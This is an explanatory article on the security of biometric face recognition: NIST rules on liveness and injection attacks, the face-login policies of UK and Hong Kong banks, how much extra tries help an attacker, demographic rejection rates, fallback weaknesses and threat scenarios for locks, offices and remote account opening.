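For remote identity proofing, NIST requires technical controls to detect signs, such as a tampered phone, that images don't come from a genuine camera. It also recommends authenticating the camera or device. NIST sets no maximum success rate for injection attacks, and warns that liveness detection gives only some protection against them.

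Two disclosure rules in the guidelines may help buyers more than the limits do. A provider must publish at least a summary of its biometric test results. It must also record which kinds of forged media it tested and how many its software missed, and give this information to business customers on request. A vendor that refuses such a request is not following the guidelines, even if it claims to.

Buyers can also ask for an independent assessment. The Kantara Initiative certifies services against NIST's guidelines, and its criteria for the new version include injection attack detection, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

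### How banks treat face login on phones

Many banks leave the face check to the phone and decide which phones to trust. In *Face recognition on new phones easily spoofed with a printed photo*, Axworthy reports that when Which? asked UK banks about phones from 2022 and 2023, 12 banking brands allowed face login only on iPhones. Nationwide accepted Android phones in Class 2 or 3, and the Co-operative Bank accepted only Class 3. NatWest and Royal Bank of Scotland also used their own liveness checks. Some of these rules may have changed since, but most UK banking apps still refuse weak face unlock.

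Lloyds Bank requires Face ID for face login and offers Android users fingerprint login instead. This rule is sensible because Face ID has resisted photos well. But banks that allow face login only on iPhones should now check how their apps treat the iPhone Duo, whose face unlock is not full Face ID.

WeLab Bank in Hong Kong suspended face login on all Android and HarmonyOS devices from 2 March 2025. This policy also excludes phones with good face unlock, such as recent Pixels, but it is simpler than keeping a list of approved models.

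Bank of Ireland customers in the Republic of Ireland can log in with a face or fingerprint but still need a PIN for payments. The bank also warns that anyone whose face or fingerprint is enrolled on the phone may be able to log in. Lloyds tells customers not to turn on biometric login if someone else is enrolled on their phone.

A bank that chooses the right phones can still build its app badly. The security company Ostorlab audited Android banking apps and found that attackers could bypass the biometric login in more than 35% of them (reported in Udinmwen, 2026, *Over 35% of Android banking apps have biometric logins that can be bypassed*).

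### Five tries against a 5% acceptance rate

Suppose the hypothetical bank's product accepts 5% of spoofs and allows five tries. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^5 \approx 0.23$$

An attacker would get in about 23% of the time if the tries were independent. But a fake that works once tends to work again, because the victim's face, the quality of the fake and the product's model don't change between tries. Android's testers rely on this when they find a fake's best position before counting attempts.

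At the extreme, fakes of 5% of customers work every time and fakes of the other 95% never do, so five tries are no better than one. A more realistic mixture might be that fakes of 4% of customers always work, and fakes of the rest have a 1% chance on each try. All three versions have an average acceptance rate of about 5%, but extra tries help the attacker by very different amounts.

| Tries allowed | Independent tries | Mixture | Same result every time |
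|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 9% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 13% | 5% |

Limiting the number of attempts works well against fakes that succeed by luck but hardly helps against those that succeed reliably. A buyer can find out which kind a product is vulnerable to by asking the laboratory for results per person, not just the total.

Lowering the limit from five tries to three may also inconvenience genuine users less than the bank expects. A customer who fails in a dark hallway will probably fail again there, so the fourth and fifth tries rarely help. A prompt to turn on a light or use a PIN would help more.

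A second factor reduces the risk in every column. If an attacker has a 1 in 50 chance of also obtaining the customer's PIN, the 23% falls to about 0.5% and the 5% to 0.1%. Banks in the UK must check at least two factors at login, according to Which?'s *The 5 biggest banking security threats and how to avoid them*.

This calculation assumes that stealing one factor doesn't help the attacker get the other. For example, a code sent by text message adds little protection if the attacker has the customer's phone.

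### The cost of a stricter setting

Raising a threshold is the simplest response to weak evidence, but it rejects more genuine users and affects some groups more than others. In the first Homeland Security round, for example, active liveness checks rejected older people about twice as often as younger people.

For identity proofing, NIST requires that results for any demographic group be no more than 25% worse than for the whole population. If matching rejects 0.6% of genuine users overall, it may reject at most 0.75% of any group. NIST limits how often matching may wrongly reject users but sets no separate limit for liveness detection, which rejected far more people in the Homeland Security tests. A buyer should therefore ask how often matching and liveness detection each reject genuine users, broken down by sex, age and skin tone.

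An operator can't fix unequal rejection rates by setting a looser threshold for the group that is rejected more often. NIST requires one fixed threshold for everyone, and an attacker could claim to belong to the group with the looser one.

It makes more sense to vary the threshold by what is at stake than to use one setting for everything. Suppose a stricter setting would make a bank's system reject an extra 3% of genuine attempts. If the bank used it for a million logins a month, there would be 30,000 more rejections. If the bank used it only for 20,000 large transfers, there would be 600 more, which staff could plausibly handle.

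### Fallback methods as a way round

Legitimate users whom the face check rejects need another way in, and attackers can use it too. Suppose a bank's face check accepts 5% of fakes, and its helpline believes 10% of the impostors who call after a rejection. An attacker who tries both gets in 14.5% of the time. A stricter face check that accepts only 1% of fakes lowers this to 10.9%. Keeping the original face check but improving the helpline so that it believes only 1% of impostors lowers it to about 6%.

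Resetting login details is the most obvious weak point in banking apps, according to Which?'s *Weak banking security is leaving customers vulnerable to fraud on stolen phones*. Chase and Monzo ask for photo ID and a selfie video to reset them. In Which?'s test, the Halifax and MBNA apps needed only credit card details and a code texted to the same phone, both of which are available to a thief who steals a phone and wallet together.

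A selfie video is a stronger fallback, but a bank that uses it still depends on its remote face check, even if customers log in every day with phone face unlock. The bank should review both the face unlock and the remote check.

NIST recommends that staff, whom it calls trusted referees, help people who can't complete the normal identity check. These staff must learn to recognise forged documents and signs that someone is under pressure. Using them costs more than sending a text message, but it helps genuine customers without giving attackers an easier automated check.

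### Retesting after updates

A review goes out of date when the vendor changes the model. NIST requires identity-proofing providers to have independent bodies test their biometric software periodically, and recommends internal tests that follow the vendor's update schedule. Providers must also document how they will tell business customers when the biometric algorithm changes.

A buyer outside the US government can put similar terms in the contract, requiring notice before each model change, the new version number, and a small retest with both fakes and genuine users. The buyer should also repeat the test after making its own change to a threshold.

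### A home lock, an office entrance and a remote account

The most likely attackers of a home lock are burglars and people who know the family. Few of them would pay for a custom mask, so the most important evidence is whether the exact lock model rejected photos in an independent test. If no such test exists, the household can use a code or key and leave face recognition off. The household should also switch off card and remote unlocking if nobody needs them.

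The household should also check how the lock starts a scan. For logins, NIST requires a deliberate action such as pressing a button, because a camera can capture someone's face when they didn't mean to log in. A lock that scans only after a touch offers similar protection and compares fewer passers-by with the family's faces.

An office has to consider both outsiders and employees who might share access. Requiring a card as well as a face makes it much harder for outsiders to get in. A stranger then needs a card, and the terminal compares their face with one cardholder's instead of, say, 1,000 employees', which makes a false match about 1,000 times less likely. The card requirement doesn't stop an employee from enrolling while wearing a pattern and then selling copies of the pattern along with the card. Supervised enrolment does, and NIST already requires staff to look for unnatural materials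 on the face during on-site identity checks.

The office also needs to protect the terminal, because some models have software flaws. Kaminsky (2024), in *Hidden dangers of biometric authentication devices*, recommends putting terminals on a separate network that office computers can't reach, changing default passwords, blocking unused sockets and installing updates. Switching off unused ways of opening the door may also stop attacks at the door, such as the forged QR code. In *Securing Enterprise Security* (2020), Trend Micro also recommends encrypting and monitoring traffic between the terminal and server. For a server room, the office might add a PIN or a guard, since few terminals have published results for masks or worn patterns.

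Remote account opening deserves the strictest review. The attacker can be anywhere, use a phone they control and try again under a different name. The bank has no earlier picture from its own app and no known phone to compare with. A certificate that covers only presentation attacks is therefore not enough, and the bank also needs evidence of how well the product resists injection attacks.

The document check may be an even bigger weakness. NIST allows automated document checks to accept up to 10% of forgeries. At that limit, a gang that submitted 1,000 forged documents could get 100 of them accepted, then pass the face check with its members' own faces. NIST therefore also requires the provider to check the applicant's details against a reliable source, such as a driver licensing agency.

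NIST combines face matching and liveness detection with confirmation codes and a notice that someone has opened an account, to protect against identity theft. The notice goes to an address the provider has validated, so a victim may learn of the fraud even if every automatic check failed. NIST also recommends checking whether the phone number has recently moved to a new user or device. A bank can add a low transfer limit for the first few weeks, which makes each fraudulent account worth less and gives victims time to respond to the notice.
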